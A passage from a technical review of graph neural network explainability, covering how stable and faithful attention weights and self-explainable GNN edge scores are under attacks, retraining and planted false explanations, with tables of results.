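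FGAI was slightly worse before the attack in four of the six cases, but better after it in all six. On Citeseer, the GAT with FGAI still lost almost five points to the attack.

### Where the robustness comes from

In an ablation on Amazon-Photo, Hu and colleagues removed terms from the objective and retrained the model. Every version kept the first term, which trains the model to match the original model's predictions. The labels below are based on the assumption that the ablation numbers its three losses in the same order as the objective, which is consistent with the discussion of the results.

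| Other terms kept | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.867 → 0.864 | 0.816 → 0.825 |
| Without similar ranking | 0.870 → 0.866 | 0.811 → 0.822 |
| Without stable prediction | 0.822 → 0.818 | 0.803 → 0.818 |
| Without stable ranking | 0.862 → 0.859 | 0.812 → 0.808 |
| Only similar ranking | 0.821 → 0.814 | 0.755 → 0.767 |
| Only stable prediction | 0.862 → 0.859 | 0.809 → 0.821 |
| Only stable ranking | 0.827 → 0.823 | 0.749 → 0.754 |
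| Unmodified model | 0.821 → 0.236 | 0.801 → 0.366 |

The GAT in the row with only similar ranking had no stability term and was trained only to copy the original's predictions and ranking. It still kept an F1 of 0.81 under the attack, while the original fell to 0.24. The stable-prediction term raises the GAT's F1 by about four points both before and after the attack. Most of the robustness must therefore come from something other than the two terms meant to provide it.

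One possible explanation is that the attack targeted the unmodified model. If so, its harmful features might fail on any model with different attention weights, even one just as vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Hu and colleagues mention adaptive attacks in their conclusion, but their description of the procedure doesn't specify which model the features targeted. Designing a new attack against each trained model, including the copy without stability terms, would show whether this explanation is correct.

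The ranking terms made little difference to the stability of attention in these two models. On the GAT, the divergence was between $1.37 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.40 \times 10^{-7}$ in every version, compared with $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for the unmodified model. All versions may have reached the same minimum divergence, which remains because the added edges dilute attention however stable the scores are.

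The transformer's results are more erratic. Removing the similar-ranking term increased the divergence 28-fold and lowered F1 before the attack from 0.848 to 0.738, so the term appears to matter for this model. But adding the stable-ranking term changed F1 by +7, +1 or −10 points, depending on which other terms were present. If the stable-ranking term is constant, as the formula implies, these changes come from random variation in training, and the drop to 0.738 may be partly random too.

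### Computing cost

On Amazon-Photo, training took about 60 seconds with FGAI, 50 with adversarial training, and 30 without either. The overhead grew on larger graphs. On ogbn-arXiv, FGAI took 20 minutes and 16,000 MiB of graphics memory, compared with 2 minutes and 4,000 MiB for the plain GAT. Hu and colleagues state that FGAI needs at most 150% of the original model's memory, but on this dataset it needed 400%. Three specialised defences (Pro-GNN, GNN-SVD and GNNGuard) took 10 to 25 minutes on the smaller graphs and ran out of memory on ogbn-arXiv.

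### From perturbed weights to a perturbed graph

FGAI's stability conditions cover changes to the attention weights, but an attacker changes the graph. Hu and colleagues argue that any disturbance eventually alters the attention vector, so a model that tolerates changes to the vector should tolerate any disturbance. To guarantee this, they would need to bound how much an added edge can change the weights, and the perturbation they search for would have to include the edge's full effect on the output.

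For one layer with fixed node representations, Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, give the exact change in the weights. Let $r$ be the total weight of the neighbours that a node loses, measured before the change, and let $u$ be the total weight of those it gains, measured after. The absolute changes in the node's attention weights then add up to

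$$\lVert p - \hat p\rVert_1 = 2\max(r, u)$$

where $p$ and $\hat p$ are the weights before and after. If a node only gains a neighbour, $r$ is zero and the total is $2u$. In the earlier softmax example, the newcomer gets 0.644 and the old neighbours together lose 0.644, so the total is 1.29. No change can exceed 2, so a radius large enough to cover this single edge would cover most other changes too.

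Even a large radius would leave out the new neighbour's message, because FGAI's fourth condition computes the perturbed prediction as a sum over the node's existing neighbours. In the earlier robotics example, that sum stays positive after some of the attention goes to the new neighbour, so the prediction looks stable. But if the new neighbour's message is −1, the prediction flips. The attack by Hu and colleagues works through the features of new nodes, which determine these messages.

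Later layers are harder to control because an added edge also changes the representations from which they compute their scores. Gany and colleagues derived a bound on how much the output of a single-head GAT can change, and compared it with a limit that applies to any two graphs with the same node features. Their bound equals this limit for a one-layer model and one added edge, and is at least as large with more edges or layers, so it never adds information. This is because it assumes the largest possible change at every node whose neighbourhood changes, even if the new neighbour gets almost no attention. The corresponding bound for GIN was informative on Cora for at least 26 layers, but stopped being informative on MUTAG within eight layers.

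Gany and colleagues propose building a sharper bound on the attention that added and removed neighbours receive. FGAI has no term that limits this attention, but capping the attention scores would limit it. If no score can exceed another by more than 1, a neighbour added to a node that already attends to 31 others gets at most $e/(e + 31)$, or 8%, of the attention. The node's weights then change by at most 0.16 in total. This bound would hold for first-layer attention in a GAT, but the cap would also make the model less able to single out one important neighbour.

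### Copying the original's ranking

The first condition treats the original attention as correct. If the original gives a weight of 0.7 to a neighbour whose short vector hardly contributes, FGAI's similar-ranking term penalises new weights that rank that neighbour lower, so the explanation can be stable and still overstate that neighbour's contribution.

The similar-prediction term doesn't correct this error, because different weights can give the same output. Hu and colleagues write that if $\alpha_1 = 0$, which makes the predictions identical, then $\tilde w = w$. Hu, Liu and colleagues make the same claim for SEAT. The earlier example of two identical neighbours is a counterexample to this claim. Matching the original's predictions is therefore weak evidence that the weights identify what those predictions depend on.

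The better evidence for faithfulness comes from the deletion test, which Hu and colleagues ran on the FGAI models. On the attacked Amazon-Photo graph, the accuracy of the transformer with FGAI fell with a slope of 0.40 when they deleted high-attention edges and 0.04 when they deleted low-attention edges. The unmodified transformer's slopes were 0.30 and 0.28, so FGAI preserved a difference between the two kinds of edges that the original model lost under attack.

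For GAT, adversarial training also preserved most of it, with slopes of 1.13 and 0.39 against FGAI's 1.15 and 0.20. On the original graph, FGAI's slopes (1.21 and 0.26) were close to those of the unmodified GAT (1.28 and 0.38). The test thus supports the claim that FGAI keeps attention about as informative under this attack as it was before. This is a weaker claim than saying the weights are faithful, which would take more than a single deletion score to establish because faithfulness metrics can disagree, as Azzolin and colleagues showed.

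### Other ways to stabilise a graph model

Training can also perturb the graph instead of the attention weights. *RADE* (2026) randomly adds and drops edges, and derives the average attention weight when the scores stay fixed. Suppose a node attends to two neighbours with equal scores, and training drops each edge with a probability of 0.2 and adds none. The first neighbour's weight is 0.5 when both edges remain and 1 when only its own does, so its average is 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.48. Multiplying the original weight by 0.8 would give 0.40, because it ignores the attention a neighbour gains when others are dropped. Training with added edges also accounts for the dilution of existing attention weights and the new neighbours' messages, both of which FGAI's perturbations omit.

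*Topologically-Stabilized Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds a stability penalty for GNNs in general and reports that, in tests on six datasets, performance typically fell by 0–4% when edges changed. This result concerns predictions, not attention. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) also addresses prediction and proves that a form of graph attention can beat plain averaging when the graph contains random false edges.

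Some defences could make attention less informative. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) adds a learned vector, called a prompt, to what a node receives from its neighbours. If an attacker cuts the edge from one neighbour, the ideal prompt equals that neighbour's features and restores the original sum. The prediction is then stable, but it depends partly on a vector that has no attention weight.

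*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* directly trains models that select their own explanations to do so consistently. It finds that inconsistency occurs mostly among unimportant features. If the same is true of attention, a method like FGAI could gain much of its stability by stabilising the order of neighbours that hardly affect the prediction.

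## Explanations that change when a model is retrained or rerun

An explanation can change even when the graph stays the same. Retraining from another random seed gives a different model, which may rank the edges differently. Some methods also produce different explanations for a single trained model, either because they start from random values or because someone reruns them on the subgraph they selected.

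### Restarting the explainer on the same model

GNNExplainer initializes its mask randomly, so its result can depend on the seed. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gave an example from a GNN that classifies sentences as positive or negative, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. One sentence, labeled positive, said a film "isn't going to win any academy awards" but would "definitely win some hearts". GNNExplainer picked out "definitely win some hearts" as the reason for the classification in one run and "win academy awards" in another.

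Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer five times on the same three-layer GCN. They compared the highest-ranked edges using the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the edges found in only one of two explanations. Two lists of six edges with none in common have a distance of 12. GNNExplainer's top six edges had an average distance of 4.39 on Tree-Grid and 4.78 on MUTAG, so two runs shared just over 60% of these edges on average. The top edge differed between runs in 43% of cases on Tree-Grid and 56% on MUTAG.

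PGExplainer was more stable, with distances of 1.38 and 3.42 for the top six. On Tree-Grid, its top edge differed in 37% of cases, but its top four edges differed by a distance of only 0.46 out of a possible 8. The runs found nearly the same four edges but ranked them differently, which matters little if only the set is shown.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer both search for a small subgraph that preserves the predicted label, and several different subgraphs can do that. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the subgraph close to those of the full graph. On Tree-Grid, this term roughly halved GNNExplainer's distance for the top six edges, to 2.21, and reduced PGExplainer's to 0.13. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer's distance fell less, from 4.78 to 3.95.

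Attention weights avoid this problem because a trained GAT computes the same weights every time it runs on the same graph. Retraining the model can still change them.

### Retraining from another seed

In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), Tai, Zhong and colleagues studied how retraining affects the explanations of self-explainable GNNs, which score edges as part of their own computation. They trained models from ten random seeds and measured the structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the resulting explanations. They used BA-2Motifs and three molecular datasets: Mutagenicity, 3MR (detecting a three-atom ring) and Benzene (detecting a benzene ring).

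*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reuses their trained GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT models. All four methods have a similar design. An encoder, such as a two-layer GIN, computes node representations. A small network then uses the representations of each edge's two nodes to give the edge a score between 0 and 1. The encoder runs again with each edge's messages multiplied by its score, and a classifier labels the graph. The methods differ mainly in how training limits the scores. For example, SMGNN penalises their total, while GAT doesn't limit them.

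This "GAT" does not use the softmax in Veličković and colleagues' network, which makes each node's weights sum to 1. Its average edge score on Mutagenicity was 0.89. A softmax would give an average of about 0.5, because a molecule has about as many bonds as atoms, so each atom has about two neighbours on average and would split a total weight of 1 between them. The results therefore apply only indirectly to softmax attention weights. Those weights may carry another risk, because Li and colleagues found them to be nearly uniform on Cora. If a node's weights differ by less than 0.01, a new seed could change how its neighbours rank with almost no effect on the prediction.

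Tai and colleagues trace the disagreement to redundancy, meaning edges that get high scores although the explanation does not need them. If training barely limits the scores, a model may lose nothing by scoring an irrelevant edge at 0.9, and the value it ends up with can depend on the seed. The edges that determine the label need high scores in every model, so they vary less. The results on Mutagenicity, with means and standard deviations over the trained models, fit this account:

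| Method | Average edge score | AUC of the explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.89 | 0.917 ± 0.060 | 93.0% |
| CAL | 0.73 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 91.2% |
| GSAT | 0.44 | 0.990 ± 0.003 | 92.4% |
| SMGNN | about 0.2 | 0.981 ± 0.004 | 89.5% |

GAT was the most accurate model, but its explanations had the lowest and most variable quality. The pattern is weaker on Benzene, where the AUC varied slightly more for SMGNN (standard deviation 0.027) than for GAT (0.022), so a size penalty does not guarantee agreement between runs.

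Tai and colleagues found redundancy difficult to eliminate, partly because graphs differ, so a penalty that suits one may be too weak for another. Researchers also choose the penalty's strength by validation accuracy, which can favour a weak penalty.

### Averaging over several models

A simple remedy is to average the edge scores of several independently trained models. Suppose an irrelevant edge gets 0.96 from one model and 0.3 from each of four others. That edge might rank first in the first model, but its average score is 0.43, while an edge that all five models depend on stays near 1.

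*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that averaging reduced the SHD between SMGNN explanations from 10.4 to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, and by about half on Benzene and Mutagenicity. Averaging five independent scores cuts random variation by a factor of about 2.2, so these drops are roughly what one would expect if each seed mostly added its own noise. Part of the agreement may come from overlap between the averages, which would share 2.5 models on average if each used five drawn from the same ten. The explanations also became more accurate, with AUC on Benzene rising from 0.844 to 0.914.

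Using five models takes about five times as much computation as using one. The averaged explanation also can't go through an ordinary fidelity test, because no single model produced it. In *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhou and colleagues address both problems by training one model to reproduce what the others agree on.

Averaging across models can also make an explanation less faithful to the model in use. Suppose that model relies on the statistics textbook from the earlier robotics example, while four others rely on the robotics citations. The average ranks the textbook low, so the user doesn't learn what drove this prediction. An average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a chemist looking for patterns in molecules but less useful to someone auditing one model.

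### Feeding a model its own explanation

The explanations of a single self-explainable GNN can also disagree. Let $h$ be the part of the model that scores the edges, and let $G_s$ be the original graph $G$ with each edge weighted by its score. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* calls the model self-consistent if it gives the same explanation for both:

$$h(G) = h(G_s)$$

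The two explanations often differed, mostly on edges that the datasets label as unimportant. The scores of important edges stayed about the same.

A model that makes the same prediction from $G_s$ as from $G$ does not necessarily produce the same explanation for both, although the paper argues that a faithful explanation implies this self-consistency. On BA-2Motifs, GSAT's predicted class never changed when the model was given only its own explanation, but some of its edge scores did.

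The proposed remedy is to train for self-consistency. The researchers train a model as usual, freeze its encoder, and then fine-tune the edge scorer and the classifier with an extra penalty on the absolute difference between the first and second explanations. Although this penalty compares a model only with itself, it also made separately trained models agree more. The table shows the SHD between SMGNN explanations from different seeds.

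| Version | BA-2Motifs | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10.44 | 16.06 | 12.65 |
| Averaged | 4.99 | 8.55 | 6.21 |
| Trained for self-consistency | 3.48 | 7.19 | 2.51 |
| Both | 1.52 | 4.14 | 1.44 |

This training can fail, as it did with GAT on Mutagenicity. The SHD fell to 0.04, but the AUC also fell, from 0.917 to 0.818. The average edge score had risen to 0.9999, so nearly every edge had a score close to 1. Multiplying messages by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the second explanation matched the first and the predicted class never changed. The explanation was therefore stable and passed the keep-only fidelity test, even though its scores barely distinguished one edge from another.

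Adding a size penalty raised the AUC to 0.983. In this shared design, however, a GAT with a size penalty is the same model as SMGNN, and the paper's results for the two are identical.

### Why some edges change score

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* traces the changes to message passing. The score of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}([h_i \,\|\, h_j])\big)$$

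where MLP is the small scoring network and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two nodes' representations. In the first pass, every edge carries its messages at full strength. In the second, the first scores weaken those messages, which changes the representations and therefore the new scores.

Suppose an edge's score is the sigmoid of $s + c - 1$, where $s$ comes from the features of the edge's two atoms and $c$ comes from two neighbouring edges. In the first pass, each neighbouring edge adds 1, its full strength, so $c$ is 2. If those edges get scores of 0.9 and 0.1, $c$ falls to 1 in the second pass. An edge with $s = 0$ then drops from 0.73 to 0.50, while an edge with $s = 3$ only drops from 0.98 to 0.95.

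The paper's latent signal hypothesis generalises this contrast. It proposes that some edges have a positive signal and score high in any surroundings, while others have a negative signal and always score low. The remaining edges have no signal, so their scores change with their surroundings. Training should give a positive signal to the edges that the prediction needs.

An edge's score can also be stable simply because a sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. If the edge's surroundings alone push its score to 0.98, a moderate change in those surroundings will hardly move the score. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that an edge has a signal of its own.

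To test the hypothesis, the researchers ran SMGNN on BA-2Motifs and correlated the change in each edge's score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. The correlation was higher for unimportant edges when the size penalty was weak, but higher for important edges under the strongest penalty, which also reduced accuracy from about 95–97% to 81%. The researchers think the penalty had become too strict for the model to keep a stable signal on the edges it needed.

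However, the masking itself causes the neighbours' scores to change. The amount by which the first scores weakened the neighbouring edges would directly measure how much an edge's surroundings changed. Neighbouring edges also share a node, so their scores would tend to change together anyway. The paper acknowledges that it infers the three kinds of edge from their behaviour without proving what causes it.

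It also derives a condition on $K$, the total score that the size penalty allows. Let $n_p$, $n_n$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of positive-signal, negative-signal and no-signal edges, with average scores $\mu_p$, $\mu_n$ and $\mu_c$. The total stays within $K$ with a probability of at least $q$ if

$$K \geq n_p\mu_p + n_n\mu_n + n_c\Big(\mu_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\Big)$$

The paper argues from this condition that a tighter limit lowers the scores of unimportant edges first. But the condition is often too loose to constrain anything. If the no-signal edges average 0.5 and $q$ is 0.9, it allows 2.0 for each of them, although no edge can score more than 1.

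### Self-Denoising

Self-Denoising, the method proposed in the same paper, lowers the scores of edges that changed between the two passes. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's two scores, the corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 and moves by 0.5, while another scores 0.7 and moves by 0.05. At strength 1, the first drops to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the second to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so their order reverses. Any strength above 0.27 is enough to reverse it.

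The method helps only if irrelevant edges are the unstable ones. An important edge that scores 0.9 and moves by 0.4 drops to 0.54, below an irrelevant edge with a steady score of 0.6. Setting the strength too high makes such errors more common. The researchers choose the strength by briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected graphs and checking validation accuracy, though they report that 0.5 or 1 usually works well.

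The table shows the AUC before and after Self-Denoising with the GIN encoder.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.993 → 0.995 | 0.973 → 0.987 | 0.835 → 0.874 | 0.917 → 0.931 |
| CAL | 0.986 → 0.987 | 0.963 → 0.977 | 0.776 → 0.791 | 0.964 → 0.969 |
| SMGNN | 0.993 → 0.995 | 0.970 → 0.986 | 0.844 → 0.881 | 0.981 → 0.985 |
| GSAT | 0.993 → 0.994 | 0.984 → 0.992 | 0.907 → 0.922 | 0.990 → 0.991 |

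The AUC rose in all 16 cases, most for GAT on Benzene. Many of the scores had little room to improve. With GraphSAGE, another encoder, the AUC rose in 15 of 16 cases, but by 1.5 points at most. The choice of encoder could matter more than the correction. GAT's AUC on Benzene was 0.921 with GraphSAGE before correction and 0.874 with GIN after it.

Self-Denoising adds only 4–6% to computing time, probably because the model already encodes the weighted graph to make its prediction, so the second explanation only requires scoring the edges again. The method also combines well with averaging, which removes errors that are partly different from those Self-Denoising removes. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) takes a related approach, feeding a model's explanations back to it repeatedly. It reports better classification accuracy, especially when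 the training data contain strong misleading correlations.

The AUC gains measure plausibility, and the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. The researchers measured how often the predicted class changed when the model saw only the explanation. For GAT, this rate fell from 2.1% to 1.2% on Benzene but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% on Mutagenicity. They note that the test favours explanations that keep almost everything, as GAT's did on Mutagenicity, and that the corrected graphs may be unlike the training data.

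A more basic objection is that scores from a second pass don't describe how the model made its original prediction. In GAT, SMGNN and GSAT, the first scores multiply the messages that lead to the prediction. If an edge scored 0.8, its messages entered the computation at 80% strength. Lowering that score to 0.4 afterwards may bring the explanation closer to the chemistry, but the model used 0.8 to make its prediction.

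### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models can have similar accuracy on the same data but need different explanations. Zhao and colleagues showed this with MixMotif, a dataset of graphs that each consist of a motif attached to a larger base graph and are labeled by motif type. They trained one GNN on data where the base graph was unrelated to the label, and another on data where the two were correlated. On test graphs with the correlation, the models had similar accuracy (0.978 and 0.994). On graphs without it, the second model's accuracy fell to 0.765, so it had been relying partly on the base graph.

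A faithful explanation should therefore highlight the motif for the first model and, at least in part, the base graph for the second. PGExplainer did this when the alignment term was added, with an AUC for finding the motif of 0.795 for the first model and 0.266 for the second. Without the term, the AUCs were 0.711 and 0.748, so the explanations wrongly suggested that the two models relied on similar parts of the graph.

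These two models were trained on different data, and changing the seed will often make less difference. Silencing edges could show whether models trained with different seeds differ at all. Suppose two models both label a molecule mutagenic, but their explanations point to different nitro groups. A tester can silence each group in turn in both models. If each model's probability falls only when the tester silences the group in its own explanation, both explanations are right about their models. If the models respond alike, at least one explanation has missed or overstated a group's effect.

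Rerunning an explainer on a fixed model is a simpler case because there is only one model to describe. If two runs give different explanations and the model uses the evidence in both, each can be partly right, but neither is complete.

On the four datasets that Tai and colleagues used, noise seems the more likely cause of much of the disagreement between seeds. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* links this disagreement to changes between a model's first and second explanations, which mostly affected edges labelled as unimportant. But each of these datasets has a known structure that determines the label, so a model gains little by relying on anything else. A citation network contains many overlapping clues, and models trained with different seeds could rely on different ones. This may have happened with the graph transformers that El and colleagues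 trained, some of which had similar accuracy but very different attention.

Explanations that agree across seeds can still be unfaithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that many self-explainable GNNs can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. If training tends to produce such a solution, every seed could give the same misleading explanation, and averaging them would leave it unchanged.

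## Edge weights trained to serve as explanations

Training a GAT rewards only accurate predictions, so its attention weights need not identify the edges that matter. Self-explainable GNNs instead learn edge scores that filter the graph before it reaches the classifier. One example is Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*.

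### How GSAT works

Like the other self-explainable GNNs in the previous section, GSAT runs its GNN once on the full graph to score the edges and again on the filtered graph to predict the label. Each edge's score $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model keeps that edge for the second pass during training.

A strict keep-or-drop choice gives no usable gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation to it. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty with strength $\beta$:

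$$\beta\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{r} + (1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-r}\Big]$$

The constant $r$ is the uninformative level, 0.7 by default. Before it is multiplied by $\beta$, the penalty on an edge is 0 at $p = 0.7$, 0.36 at $p = 1$, and 1.20 at $p = 0$. An edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.7 and is dropped from 30% of samples. The classifier can't rely on such an edge, so if the label depends on it, raising $p$ to 1 can lower the prediction loss enough to offset the penalty. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities.

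The penalty comes from a principle called the information bottleneck. The filtered graph $G_S$ should reveal as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the input graph $G$:

$$\max\ I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Miao and colleagues limit information rather than size because the relevant part of a graph can be small, large or scattered. For example, the groups of atoms that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons.

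Unlike softmax weights, these probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so adding an edge doesn't automatically lower the probabilities of the others. It can still affect those probabilities by changing the node representations from which the model computes them.

### The case for training the scores

Miao and colleagues distrust GAT weights because of the negative results on attention in language processing and because several weights per edge are hard to combine. They also criticise post-hoc explainers for querying a model that never learned to classify subgraphs. On Mutag, PGExplainer and another explainer, GraphMask, found good explanations in the first five to ten rounds of training, then worse ones as their training loss kept falling.

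The table shows AUC averaged over ten seeds, with GIN as the underlying network. In Spurious-Motif, one of three motifs determines the label. The rest of the graph also matches the label with probability $b$ in the training data, but not in the test data.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | Digits | Spurious-Motif, $b$ = 0.5 | $b$ = 0.7 | $b$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
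| PGExplainer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DIR | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| GSAT | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned from a trained GIN | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

PGExplainer scores lower in Miao and colleagues' experiments than in the paper that introduced it. They attribute the difference to explaining a newly trained model each time instead of a selected one.

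These scores measure plausibility, which can be far from faithfulness, as the Spurious-Motif results show. At $b = 0.7$, the fine-tuned GSAT had an AUC of 0.86 but classified only 41% of test graphs correctly, where chance is 33%. GSAT trained from scratch had a lower AUC but a higher accuracy of 49%. A model that misclassifies most graphs can hardly be using the motif as the dataset intends, even if its edge weights highlight the right edges.

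In an ablation at the same setting, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.66 without the penalty and to 0.56 without the random draws. Miao and colleagues infer from the second result that deterministic attention, such as a GAT's, may not be interpretable. But the ablated model used unnormalised scores in GSAT's two-pass design, so it wasn't a GAT. Removing the random draws also lowered the AUC less, from 0.87 to 0.76, with PNA, a more expressive network.

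They also prove that if a subgraph determines the label and the label determines the subgraph, apart from independent noise, then that subgraph maximises the information-bottleneck objective. The second condition is strict and fails if, for example, either of two chemical groups can make a molecule mutagenic.

### Causal and size-penalised versions

SMGNN filters the graph in a similar way to GSAT but trains the filter differently. It penalizes the total score and also has a penalty that pushes each score towards 0 or 1. An irrelevant edge should therefore end up near 0 in SMGNN, whereas it ends up near 0.7 in GSAT, so a score of 0.7 can mark an important edge in SMGNN but an irrelevant one in GSAT.

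Causal versions try to separate the part of the graph that determines the label from parts that are only correlated with it. CAL trains one classifier to predict the label from the explanation and another to predict every class with equal probability from the remainder. It also combines one graph's explanation with another's remainder and trains the model to predict the first graph's label. DIR also splits and recombines graphs during training, and its explanations contain a fixed share of each graph.

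### Averaging graphs or averaging predictions

In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) argue that models like GSAT handle their own probabilities incorrectly. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of keeping an edge, the prediction should be an average over the possible subgraphs. In practice, the models build one "soft" graph, with each edge weakened according to its probability, and classify that. The two procedures agree only if the classifier is linear in the edge weights:

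$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[G_S]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_S)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this fails even for a linear GNN with more than one layer. Suppose a single draw keeps an edge, in both directions, with probability 0.5. In two layers, a message can cross the edge and come back. In a sampled graph, it returns at full strength or not at all, so its average strength is 0.5. A soft graph halves the message's strength on each crossing, so it returns at 0.25.

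To test how much the predictions depended on the scores, they replaced the scores with random ones that had a similar mean and spread. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, this changed GSAT's output two to three times less than that of a version that averaged over sampled subgraphs. They regard high sensitivity as a sign of faithfulness. High sensitivity shows that the classifier uses the scores, but not that the scores reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

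Their fix, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one layer, which keeps the output closer to linear. GMT-sam samples many subgraphs, averages the predictions, then trains a new classifier with the edge scorer frozen. On Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.7$, GMT-sam raised the AUC from GSAT's 0.73 to 0.85 and the accuracy from 44% to 54%. About half of the accuracy gain came from the new classifier. The AUC gain may look larger than it is, because Miao and colleagues had already reached 0.86 by fine-tuning.

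### Comparison with random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* that filtering the graph doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. They tested GISST, which uses size-penalised attention, and three models that compare the input with learned examples called prototypes. They measured Fid+, Fid− and a smoother version of Fid−, and compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size.

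The random subgraph scored at least as well as the model's explanation in 15 of 42 comparisons, counting only combinations of model and dataset with usable accuracy. On a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, GISST's explanations did worse than random ones on all three measures. One prototype model classified BA-2Motifs perfectly, yet deleting its explanations almost never changed a prediction (Fid+ of 0.01, compared with 0.50 for random subgraphs).

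Many of the differences were within the variation between the five runs, and the tests have the usual out-of-distribution problem. Christiansen and colleagues also suggest that the prototype models' explanations may be faithful in terms of prototypes but lose accuracy when translated into edges and nodes. The GISST results are therefore more relevant here. The tests did not include GSAT.

### How an irrelevant node can carry the label

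A more serious failure is possible because the edge scorer takes the whole graph as input. It can predict the label itself and signal it to the classifier through its choice of explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an artificial dataset, RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red.

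Suppose a graph has 10 red nodes and 12 blue ones. The scorer counts them and selects the violet node because there are more blue nodes than red. Otherwise, it would have selected the green node. The classifier receives only the selected node and has learned that violet means "positive" and green means "negative". The model always predicts the right label, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the label. Another model could swap the roles of violet and green and work equally well.

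Their theorem applies under four conditions:

- The graph determines the label without noise.
- The scores take only two values: 1 for the explanation and a baseline for everything else ($r$ in GSAT, 0 in SMGNN and CAL).
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- Every graph contains the same special nodes, one for each class. Together these form what the paper calls an anchor set.

GSAT, CAL, SMGNN, GMT-lin and LRI (a relative of GSAT for geometric data) can then reach the lowest possible expected loss by selecting only the special node for the correct class. The theorem uses node scores, but the analysis also applies to edges.

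Such explanations even receive lower penalties than truthful ones. In GSAT with $r = 0.7$, the penalty is 0.36 for selecting one node and 3.6 for a truthful explanation with ten nodes. An extension of the theorem replaces the special nodes with small subgraphs, which may differ from graph to graph. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the loss is no higher than with the true explanation.

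This is compatible with the result of Miao and colleagues, who proved that the true subgraph maximises the information-bottleneck objective but not that it is the only one to do so. When the labels have no noise, the choice between green and violet reaches the same maximum, because it reveals the label completely and nothing else about the graph.

### Planting a false explanation

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then deliberately trained models to give false explanations. They removed the usual penalties and added a term that pushed the scores of chosen nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0. The table shows the results for GSAT over five seeds. F1 measures how closely the explanations matched the chosen nodes.

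| Dataset | Planted explanation | Accuracy, normal → manipulated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | The green or the violet node | 100% → 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Digits | Two background patches, chosen by class | 94.7% → 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Mutagenicity | Hydrogen atoms or carbon atoms | 80.6% → 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Sentences | The comma or the full stop | 84.0% → 82.6% | 97.2% |

The method also worked on DIR and SMGNN, except that SMGNN's F1 on the test sentences was only 59%. Those sentences differ from the training data, and on validation sentences that resembled it, the F1 was 96.5%.

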